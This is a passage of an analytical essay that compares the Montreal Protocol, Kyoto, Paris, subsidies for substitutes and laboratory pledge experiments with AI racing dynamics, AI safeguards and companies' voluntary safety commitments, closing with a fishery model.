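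Chips still matter, since running a model for millions of users takes many of them and training a new one takes more. But outsiders can use a published model without paying to train it, and restrictions on chips give them a reason to build their own chips. China has put public money into domestic chipmaking, and Huawei sells AI chips of its own design. As these alternatives improve, outsiders lose less by being excluded and the participation threshold rises, so chips are more useful as a bargaining tool before the alternatives catch up.

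## Making the alternative cheap: substitutes and payments

In the trade model above, penalties leave the gain from free riding, $\alpha-\beta$, in place and add a loss to outweigh it. A cheap substitute reduces $\alpha$, the saving from not cutting emissions. Once $\alpha$ falls below $\beta$, a country does best to cut even if nobody else does. A payment larger than $\alpha-\beta$ has the same effect on the country that receives it. Governments used both substitutes and payments against CFCs, and subsidies for substitutes have since done more to limit climate change than trade penalties have.

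### Why DuPont came to support a ban

CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. By the 1980s manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and cars, blow foam for insulation and food trays, and clean circuit boards. No single chemical could replace them in all these uses. Spray cans could use hydrocarbons, and electronics firms eventually learned to clean boards with water or skip the cleaning, but refrigeration needed a new gas.

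DuPont, the largest producer, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. The company then lost interest. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace paper, dates the suspension of its research to the start of the Reagan administration, when regulation began to look unlikely. DuPont itself wrote in a 1986 statement that substitutes could be ready in roughly five years but that the incentives to develop them had been missing. The new gas would cost several times as much as a CFC, so it had no buyers as long as CFCs were legal.

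The Montreal Protocol was likely to create those buyers. Even so, DuPont's chief executive told three US senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a scientific panel organized by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over populated northern latitudes, and DuPont announced before the end of the month that it would stop making CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, the company's Joseph Glas attributed the change to the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a new market with better margins.

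Both explanations can be true. The new measurements explain why DuPont acted that month, and the expected profits help explain why it did not keep fighting. The researcher Jehn writes that the producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, but "found" overstates how far DuPont had got. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that alternatives for refrigeration were still at least five years away when DuPont called for the ban. The company had a promising molecule but no product yet, which was apparently enough for it to support a ban.

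Limits on production also raise prices, and the firms that hold the production quotas keep the difference. *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency considered recovering these profits through fees, an auction of production rights, or a requirement to recycle. Congress instead taxed CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound. The tax took some of the profits and narrowed the price gap between CFCs and their substitutes. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) describes how the United States later used allowances rather than a tax to control hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder ozone-depleting gases that served as a stopgap.

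### Expert panels and exemptions

To set a deadline, a government has to know how fast industry can switch, but the firms that know best may exaggerate the difficulty. The treaty's members set up the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel in 1990 to give them independent advice. Its committees, each covering a group of uses such as foams or medical products, bring together engineers from companies, governments and universities. Because the committees include both users of the chemicals and sellers of alternatives, a producer who claims that nothing else works has to answer questions from competitors. Governments tightened the schedule several times as the committees reported progress.

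Some uses had no good substitute, and waiting for one would have delayed the ban on other uses. Since 1992, governments have been able to nominate a use as essential if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. The panel reviews the nomination, and the members then approve a fixed quantity for a limited time. Asthma inhalers were the main essential use of CFCs. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because there is no effective alternative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

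How long a phase-out takes depends partly on the test for exemptions. For the pesticide methyl bromide, members accepted a weaker test, which let a use continue if a ban would cause "significant market disruption". Jehn describes how American farmers lobbied for this wording and delayed the phase-out by several years, mostly to protect crops such as strawberries. Research before the deadline had suggested that growers could replace the pesticide fairly easily, and they eventually did.

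### Paying poorer countries' added costs

Since 1991 rich members have paid into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs developing countries incur to comply. Its budgets for 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion, though this total may count some money twice because the fund carries unspent amounts forward. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Even the larger total averages under $200 million a year, which is very little for a worldwide change in industrial chemistry.

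Under the fund's rules for HFCs, the "added costs" a manufacturer can claim include new equipment, patents, the safe handling of flammable gases and, for a time, higher running costs (Multilateral Fund, 2025). A chemical producer can claim for the profit it loses by closing a plant and for compensation to its workers. The fund also trains repair technicians and customs officers. It caps grants per kilogram of HFCs given up. The cap for makers of household refrigerators is $13.76, so a factory that gives up 20 tons a year could receive up to about $275,000. Countries get the money in installments and have to report on each one before they receive the next.

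Paying firms to stop a harmful activity can also tempt them to start it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that the destruction would cost less than €100 million, while the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. The Multilateral Fund largely avoids this problem by covering costs rather than paying for the value of the avoided harm. It also excludes factory capacity installed after a cut-off date, so nobody can profit by building a plant just to be paid to convert it.

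China and India joined only after this money was on offer, which is good evidence that payments mattered to participation. It doesn't show that each grant was needed, since some factories would have modernized anyway. Donors have become less generous. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported the technical panel's estimate that countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new, although the Ozone Secretariat described the package as adequate.

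### How solar power and batteries became cheap

Governments could ban CFCs while substitutes were still expensive because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But energy is a large part of the cost of nearly everything, so no government was going to ban coal while the alternative cost ten times as much.

Many manufactured goods get cheaper as producers gain experience, and a learning curve describes the pattern:

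$$C(x)=C_1\,x^{-b}$$

Here $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $x$ is total output so far, and $b$ measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the percentage fall per doubling is $1-2^{-b}$. Solar panel costs have fallen by about 20% per doubling over the long run, which corresponds to $b\approx0.32$. Suppose panels cost $5 a watt when the world has made one gigawatt (GW) of them. After ten doublings, at 1,024 GW, they would cost $5\times0.8^{10}$, or about 54 cents a watt.

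The formula also shows what a subsidy can achieve. Suppose solar can compete unaided at $1 a watt, and a government covers any cost above that until the cost falls to $1.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Output needed to reach $1 a watt | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 GW | $15 billion |
| 20% | 148 GW | $64 billion |
| 10% | about 40,000 GW | about $7 trillion |

The subsidy is a good investment for a group of rich countries at a rate of 20%, but hopeless at 10%. Whether subsidies can start a self-sustaining process therefore depends heavily on the technology, and governments can't be sure of the rate in advance.

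Satellite owners were early buyers of solar cells because they would pay very high prices for power in orbit. Japan subsidized rooftop panels from 1994. Germany went further in 2000 with a law that required grid companies to buy solar power at a high fixed price for twenty years and pass the cost on to their customers. Investors could borrow against that guaranteed income, orders grew, and manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, built larger factories to fill them. Prices fell as a result, which opened markets that needed less subsidy, and sales there funded further expansion.

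A learning curve shows only a correlation, and lower prices also lead people to buy more solar panels. In 2018, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik tried to separate the causes of the fall in panel costs by tracing it to factors such as silicon, cell efficiency and factory size. They attributed about 60% of the fall since 1980 to policies that enlarged the market, and much of the rest to publicly funded research.

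The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, 41% below the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. The world added about 450 GW of solar capacity that year, bringing the total to nearly 1,900 GW. Battery prices have also fallen, helped first by demand for laptops and phones and then by subsidies for electric cars. The research firm BloombergNEF found an average price of $108 per kilowatt-hour for battery packs in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010. Drivers bought about 20 million electric cars in 2025, roughly a quarter of all new cars.

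Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 75% higher in 2024 than in 1990. So far, new solar plants have mostly met growing demand instead of replacing coal and gas plants, which owners keep running because they have already paid for them (fossil-fuel lock-in). Solar power has still helped by the definition of success used here, since emissions would have risen further without it. But a cheap alternative doesn't remove the old technology by itself, and the ozone treaty combined substitutes with a ban on the old chemicals.

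### Substitutes with harms of their own

HFCs solved the ozone problem but made the climate problem worse. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, mainly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without new limits, annual emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tons of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut HFCs by 80 to 85%, rich countries by 2036 and the rest by 2045 or 2047. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified it, allAfrica reported.

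World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fall may overstate the trend, because most developing countries' limits are based on their use in 2020 to 2022, which gave them a reason to buy heavily in those years. The Ozone Secretariat expects the Kigali Amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by 2050 and up to 0.5°C by 2100. Governments took nearly three decades after the Montreal Protocol to limit these substitutes, and then did so fairly easily because they already had the treaty, the panel and the fund.

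Leaks of chemicals used as ingredients, or feedstocks, could delay the ozone layer's recovery, but the exemption for this use has proved harder to close. Reimann and colleagues trace much of the growth in this use to products that governments want more of. Factories use carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting chemical, to make the gases now replacing HFCs, and HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric-car batteries. Luke Western, one of the researchers, called this "quite ironic" in Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected*.

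The remedy here is to reduce leaks from factories rather than find another substitute. If factories leaked only 0.5% of their feedstocks, as negotiators assumed, ozone over the middle latitudes would recover in 2066, just a year later than with no leaks. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

### What would replace a dangerous AI system?

A replacement for a CFC only had to do one job, such as cooling a refrigerator, whereas customers buy general-purpose AI because one system does many jobs. A safer system of equal capability would be the closest equivalent to HFC-134a, but nobody has demonstrated a design for one. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero began with about $30 million, while leading developers spend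 billions.

Narrow tools are a more available substitute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists and can't send an email or write malicious code. But narrow tools have to compete with general models that are also getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Solar power faced easier competition, because the cost of electricity from coal had barely fallen in decades.

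The remaining option is to keep general-purpose systems and make their safeguards cheaper. Researchers call the extra cost of a safe system, in money, performance or time, the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Recent evidence suggests that for some safeguards this tax is small and falling:

- In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for help with weapons. They cut the success rate of attempts to get around the main model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also used 23.7% more computing power and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. A new version in January 2026 needed only about 1% more computing power and refused about 0.05% of requests. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.
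- O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did no measurable damage to the model's other abilities. The model resisted extensive attempts to retrain it on the missing material, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. It could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

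Other safeguards have larger drawbacks. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to refuse harmful requests. Training on blunt refusals lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by about 30 percentage points. Training on examples that included reasoning lowered it by only about 7 points, but those models gave many more harmful answers than the ones trained on blunt refusals. OpenAI researchers found in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

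Delay can also discourage safety testing. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests and released it 25 days later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, the day OpenAI announced the postponement. A few weeks is a modest delay, but a developer that expects its rivals to keep releasing models will hesitate to accept one often.

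These figures mostly concern misuse, where developers know roughly what they want to block. They are little help in estimating the cost of ensuring that a highly capable system doesn't pursue aims its developers never intended, because no one knows how to do that reliably. Developers also can't yet measure a model's safety nearly as well as chemists could measure whether a new gas destroyed ozone, so a customer who would pay extra for a safer model has trouble telling which one it is.

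### Can cheaper safety make things worse?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people who can't stop a dangerous technology should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, an idea now called differential technology development. Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022, recommending delays to technologies that increase risk and faster work on those that reduce it, such as safety features, defenses against misuse and safer substitutes. The approach suits structural risks because it doesn't require competitors to act against their interests. Even a developer in a close race may adopt a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

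The main objection is that cheaper safety can lead to more deployment. Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk per use by a fraction $r$ and multiplies the number of uses by $g$. Total risk falls only if

$$g\,(1-r)<1$$

A safeguard that halves the risk per use therefore increases total risk if use more than doubles, while one that removes 90% of the risk per use does so only if use grows more than tenfold. The formula assumes that risk rises in proportion to use. That assumption fits fraud better than a single catastrophic failure, which might follow from the first release of a very capable model.

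Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the usual example. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make models follow their users' intentions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times larger that lacked the training. The method soon made ChatGPT a commercial success. Christiano, who had helped develop it, argued in 2023 that it had sped up AI only modestly, because companies would have found other ways to make models useful, and that later safety work depended on it. Nobody can test what would have happened without the method, but it clearly made models both better behaved and more attractive to deploy.

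Anthropic's classifiers are a more direct case. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological weapons. Under its own policy, it could release the model only with the classifiers in place, so they made the release possible as well as safer.

This objection is weaker where a rule limits what developers may deploy, as the ozone treaty limited CFCs. Cheap safeguards make such a rule easier to pass because complying costs the industry less. They might even lead a company to lobby for it, as DuPont did. But DuPont expected to profit from substitutes it had patented, whereas AI developers publish many of their safety methods. Publishing helps safety because competitors can use the methods, but it also means a developer gains less from a law that requires everyone to use them.

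Payments could help smaller developers and poorer countries cover the cost of testing and safeguards. They would be less useful with the leaders of an AI race. The Multilateral Fund can compensate a factory for lost profits because an accountant can estimate them. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power can't estimate the value of its lead in the same way, and probably wouldn't sell that lead anyway.

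## Voluntary pledges and why they erode under competition

A pledge is easier to negotiate than a trade ban or a fund, because nobody has to punish or pay anyone. It also does less, because it doesn't reduce the gain from free riding. It only tells other governments what a country intends, which lets them criticize it for falling short and may make some more willing to act because they believe they won't be acting alone. That belief can be enough in a coordination game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, unless the harm to a country's reputation from breaking its promise would outweigh the benefit of avoiding the cuts.

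### Kyoto

In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that emissions had instead risen 32% by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target at home, but none did.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialized countries legal limits, which averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Barrett's figures for 2005, which leave out forests and land use, show how far some countries were from their limits three years before these applied:

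| | Limit, relative to base year (usually 1990) | Change by 2005 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | −7% | +16% | 23 over |
| **Canada** | −6% | +25% | 31 over |
| **Japan** | −6% | +7% | 13 over |
| **United Kingdom** | −12.5% | −15% | 2 under |
| **Russia** | 0% | −29% | 29 under |

The United States signed the Kyoto treaty but never ratified it, partly because it feared that industry would move to countries without limits. Its absence gave the other countries more bargaining power. Before they would ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. Russia could join at no cost, because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, and it could sell the unused part of its allowance. Like the ozone treaty, Kyoto had an entry clause, but it had no trade ban, so a country lost nothing by staying out once the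 treaty took effect.

Kyoto also had a penalty on paper. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But each country could refuse a limit for the next period or leave the treaty. Canada left in 2011, when its environment minister said staying would require buying about C$14 billion in credits. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new limits.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that the countries that remained did meet their first limits, some with the help of credits. Aichele and Felbermayr, cited earlier on leakage, estimated that Kyoto lowered emissions inside the countries with limits by about 7%, but found no effect on emissions from what those countries consumed, because imports made up the difference.

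### Paris

The shared goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own target, and it must submit a new one every five years and report its progress to expert reviewers, but it is not obliged to reach the target. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, calls the Kyoto Protocol narrow but deep, since only 37 countries ended up with binding limits, and Paris broad but shallow, with 195 signatories.

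Harstad also gives a theoretical argument for shallow agreements. Suppose $m$ countries join, each gains $c$ from every unit of another's cuts, and $b$ measures how steeply the cost of cutting rises. When a country sets its pledge, it gives the gains of other members a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for a fully cooperative bargain. Each member then cuts

$$x=\frac{w\,(m-1)\,c}{b}$$

and membership beats free riding as long as $m\le 1+2/w$. With $w=1$, only three countries join, and each cuts $2c/b$. With $w=0.1$, 21 countries join. Each gives the others a tenth of the weight, but there are ten times as many others, so each again cuts $2c/b$ and the total is seven times as large.

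The advantage disappears once there are no more countries to attract. If only twenty countries emit enough to matter, lowering $w$ to 0.01 attracts no new countries and shrinks each country's cut to $0.19c/b$. Harstad concludes that pledges beat binding limits only if many countries are worth attracting and few would take part regardless. These conditions fit the 2010s better than the 1990s, since several developing countries had become large emitters by then. He considers both designs second best.

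The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on January 27, 2026. That month its government said it would also leave the 1992 convention under which all these talks take place. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in 2025 that the second withdrawal from the agreement would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. The withdrawal's effect on other countries' willingness to act could be larger, but it is too early to measure.

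Global greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, which would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. The most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible requires a 45% cut, and even then warming passes 1.5°C before coming back down. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported that UNEP now calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable".

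Projected warming has nevertheless fallen since 2015, when the research group Climate Action Tracker expected about 3.6°C by 2100 under the policies then in force. Its latest estimates, in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), are 2.7°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1°C if they also keep their binding long-term promises. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that UNEP's figure for national commitments is also 2.6°C.

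It is unclear how much of that improvement is due to Paris. Its defenders can point out that nearly every government now has a target and has to report on it, and that investors plan around those targets. Nathaniel Keohane, who heads a climate think tank, argues in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that this transparency was starting to work as intended. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But solar power was getting cheaper long before 2015, for reasons that had little to do with the agreement, and it would have lowered the projections anyway.

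Barrett told the same outlet that when India announced in 2015 that it would double its coal production, the rest of the world "pretty much shrugged its shoulders". The political scientist Jessica Green thinks lobbying by fossil fuel companies is a bigger obstacle than the free riding Barrett emphasizes. If she is right, even a well-designed treaty would be hard to get through national politics.

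The latest round of pledges is stronger evidence against Paris than any of this. Reviews every five years were supposed to strengthen targets, but the 2035 targets left Climate Action Tracker's projection unchanged, and the group judges that progress has stalled for five years. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments at the November 2026 conference in Turkey failed to agree on guidance for future pledges or on the work program for cutting emissions. Governments as a group promise too little, though they come fairly close to doing what they promise, since projected warming under current policies and under near-term targets differs by only 0.1°C.

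### Pledges in the laboratory

Researchers can run the same game with and without pledges in a laboratory. Milinski and colleagues devised an influential one in 2008. Six students each got €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90% chance of losing it all. If all six gave €2 every round, each would keep €20, whereas if nobody gave anything, each would keep €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

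Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that the groups failed mainly because the players were not allowed to communicate. The game has two stable outcomes, so the players only have to coordinate on the better one, which a treaty could help them do. But this depends on everyone knowing where the threshold lies.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested that idea with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

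If everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who withholds five expensive chips saves €5 but triggers a loss of €15, so the player does better by keeping the promise. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs the player who gives it €1 but is worth only €0.20 to that player, €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group of ten, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

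| | Proposed group total | Pledged | Contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold and loss known** | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Size of loss uncertain** | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Threshold uncertain** | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both uncertain** | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the other players but gave about half as much as they did. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a later experiment in which groups could still cooperate if the uncertainty about the threshold was small enough. So better science could help, but only if it greatly narrows the range of possible thresholds.

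The Paris Agreement adds a review of countries' pledges, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this kind of review in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. They put 195 students in groups of five, with an uncertain threshold for avoiding catastrophe, and had some of the groups grade each member on the German school scale from 1 to 6. Review raised the targets that groups set and the amounts that members pledged, but had much less effect on what they gave. It worked best when players knew their peers would grade them at the end. Contributions were then 19% higher than without review, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. That is a useful reduction for a measure that takes almost no effort, but review is a poor substitute for a game in which cooperation is in each player's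 interest.

Penalties for breaking a pledge may not help if players choose how much to pledge. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), 371 participants played in groups of three. Each player earned more by producing more but also raised everyone's risk of disaster. In some groups, members who joined an agreement paid a fine for every unit above their own pledge. Most joined and kept their pledges, but they had pledged so little that emissions did not fall. Countries' record under the Paris Agreement looks more like this result than like the broken promises in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. Del Ponte and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels in which groups contributed more when they negotiated a single commitment for everyone.

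Countries can also spend money on protecting only themselves, for instance with sea walls. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, added this option to a game with 7,504 students. Each group of four had two rich players with 120 units and two poor ones with 80. Each player would lose everything unless the group spent 160 units on shared protection or that player spent 60 on their own. A group would keep 240 units if it paid only for shared protection, and 160 if everyone bought their own. The average group kept 86, because many paid for both kinds of protection and others did not fully pay for either.

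In all 34 countries, rich players bought private protection more often than poor players (62% against 32% overall). Rich players also gave a smaller share of their wealth to the common solution, and poor players were more than twice as likely to end up with no protection. Groups did better when members contributed early and when more of them matched what others gave. This is one argument for pledges, which can signal an early contribution, as long as members then make it.

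Like the trade experiment, these games are better evidence of which features make promises hold than of how often governments will keep them, because governments answer to voters and lobbyists.

### A model of racing

In the climate games, each player chooses how much to give up for a common benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first transformative AI, in which only the winner's restraint reduces the risk of disaster. Each team has a random capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's $s$ is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival wins safely. The "enmity" $e$ is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's victory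 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity, $e$, is 1, both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing 0.19. If the leader chooses 0.3, the runner-up could only draw level by dropping to zero, where disaster is certain and winning is worthless. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead. More generally, it chooses $s=\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

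If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same level. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $n$ teams, that level is $1/(ne)$, again up to 1. The probability of disaster is then:

| | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 67% |
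| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% |

More teams raise the danger because the gap between the best two tends to shrink as the field grows. Information raises it because the best two are usually close. A team in the dark can't tell whether one more cut in safety would win the race, while a team that knows its rival is just behind has to cut nearly everything. (A team that finds itself far ahead can relax, but that happens less often.)

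This is consistent with the earlier point that developers in a coordination game need reliable information about each other, because that point concerned information about restraint, and teams in the model learn only about capability. The model also assumes that the teams race only once, that they cannot make an agreement, and that every precaution slows them down. Safeguards that cause little delay, such as Anthropic's classifiers, weaken that last assumption. A pledge without enforcement changes nothing in the model unless it lowers enmity, for example by convincing each team that the other would use its victory decently.

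### What AI companies promised

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. Like the Paris Agreement, the commitments let signatories set their own limits and contained no penalty.

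In 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google denied this. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies in 2025 on a similar set of promises to the White House. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. The scores measure what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores show.

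Several frameworks let developers relax their commitments if competitors don't show the same restraint. OpenAI's, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say so publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a comparable provision in a footnote.

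Such clauses can be defended. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint protects few people, and in the 34-nation experiment, players who matched what others did helped their groups succeed. Europe made its climate offers conditional too. In 1992 it offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did, and before Kyoto it offered a 15% cut on the same terms. The others refused both times, and Europe then dropped the tax and settled for an 8% cut. Conditional promises support cooperation only if enough others respond to them; otherwise, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

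Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped its original promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It kept a narrower promise to consider delay if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is very close to the model's prediction that the size of a developer's lead limits how far it can prioritize safety.

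The conditions under which pledges worked in the laboratory mostly don't hold for AI. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to become catastrophic, and the thresholds in company frameworks are the companies' own estimates, which they can revise. Repeated dealings can make promises credible, but Dasdan (2025) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the players must be patient, expect the game to continue and be able to observe one another. A developer who thinks the first very capable system will decide the contest does not expect the game to continue.

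Legislators have begun to penalize companies that break their safety pledges. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law should deter companies from quietly ignoring their frameworks. But each company still writes its own framework, so it can avoid a fine by promising less, as participants in Del Ponte's study did.

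Companies have sometimes held back an AI model when no law required it, and in two cases others released a similar one within months. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Two graduate students published a replica that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

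In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave access to selected companies and maintainers of widely used programs so that they could fix the flaws first. This was useful even if rivals were about to catch up, because a few months' head start helps people who are fixing software. Anthropic also lost less revenue than it would have by shelving the model, because it could charge the selected users for access.

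## Capping the total and dividing it: fishing quotas, emissions permits and compute limits

The limits that countries and companies pledge for themselves usually add up to too little restraint. Under a cap, an authority first sets the total amount of an activity allowed, then divides it into shares and penalizes anyone who exceeds their share. The best evidence on caps comes from fishing, because researchers can compare thousands of fisheries.

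### Why open fishing grounds run down

In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why fishers on open water catch so much and earn so little. Economists usually combine his argument with a model of fish growth by the biologist Milner Schaefer. In that model, a stock of size $N$ grows each year by

$$rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the largest stock the sea can support, and $r$ is the growth rate when fish are scarce. The stock grows slowly when it has few fish to breed or when the fish are crowded, and fastest when it is half of $K$. Each boat catches a fraction $q$ of the stock, so $E$ boats catch $qEN$. The stock settles where the catch equals the growth:

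$$N=K\left(1-\frac{qE}{r}\right)$$

If fish sell at a price $p$ and a boat costs $c$ a year to run, each boat earns a profit of $pqN-c$. Under open access, new boats keep arriving until that profit is zero, which happens at

$$N=\frac{c}{pq}$$

Neither $r$ nor $K$ appears in this formula. The price of fish, the cost of boats and the quality of the gear determine how many fish are left, however fast the fish breed.

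Suppose $r=0.5$, $K=1000$, $p=1$, $q=0.001$ and $c=0.2$.

| | Boats | Stock | Catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open access** | 400 | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| **Boats limited to 200** | 200 | 600 | 120 | 80 |
| **Boats limited to 200, $q$ doubles** | 200 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
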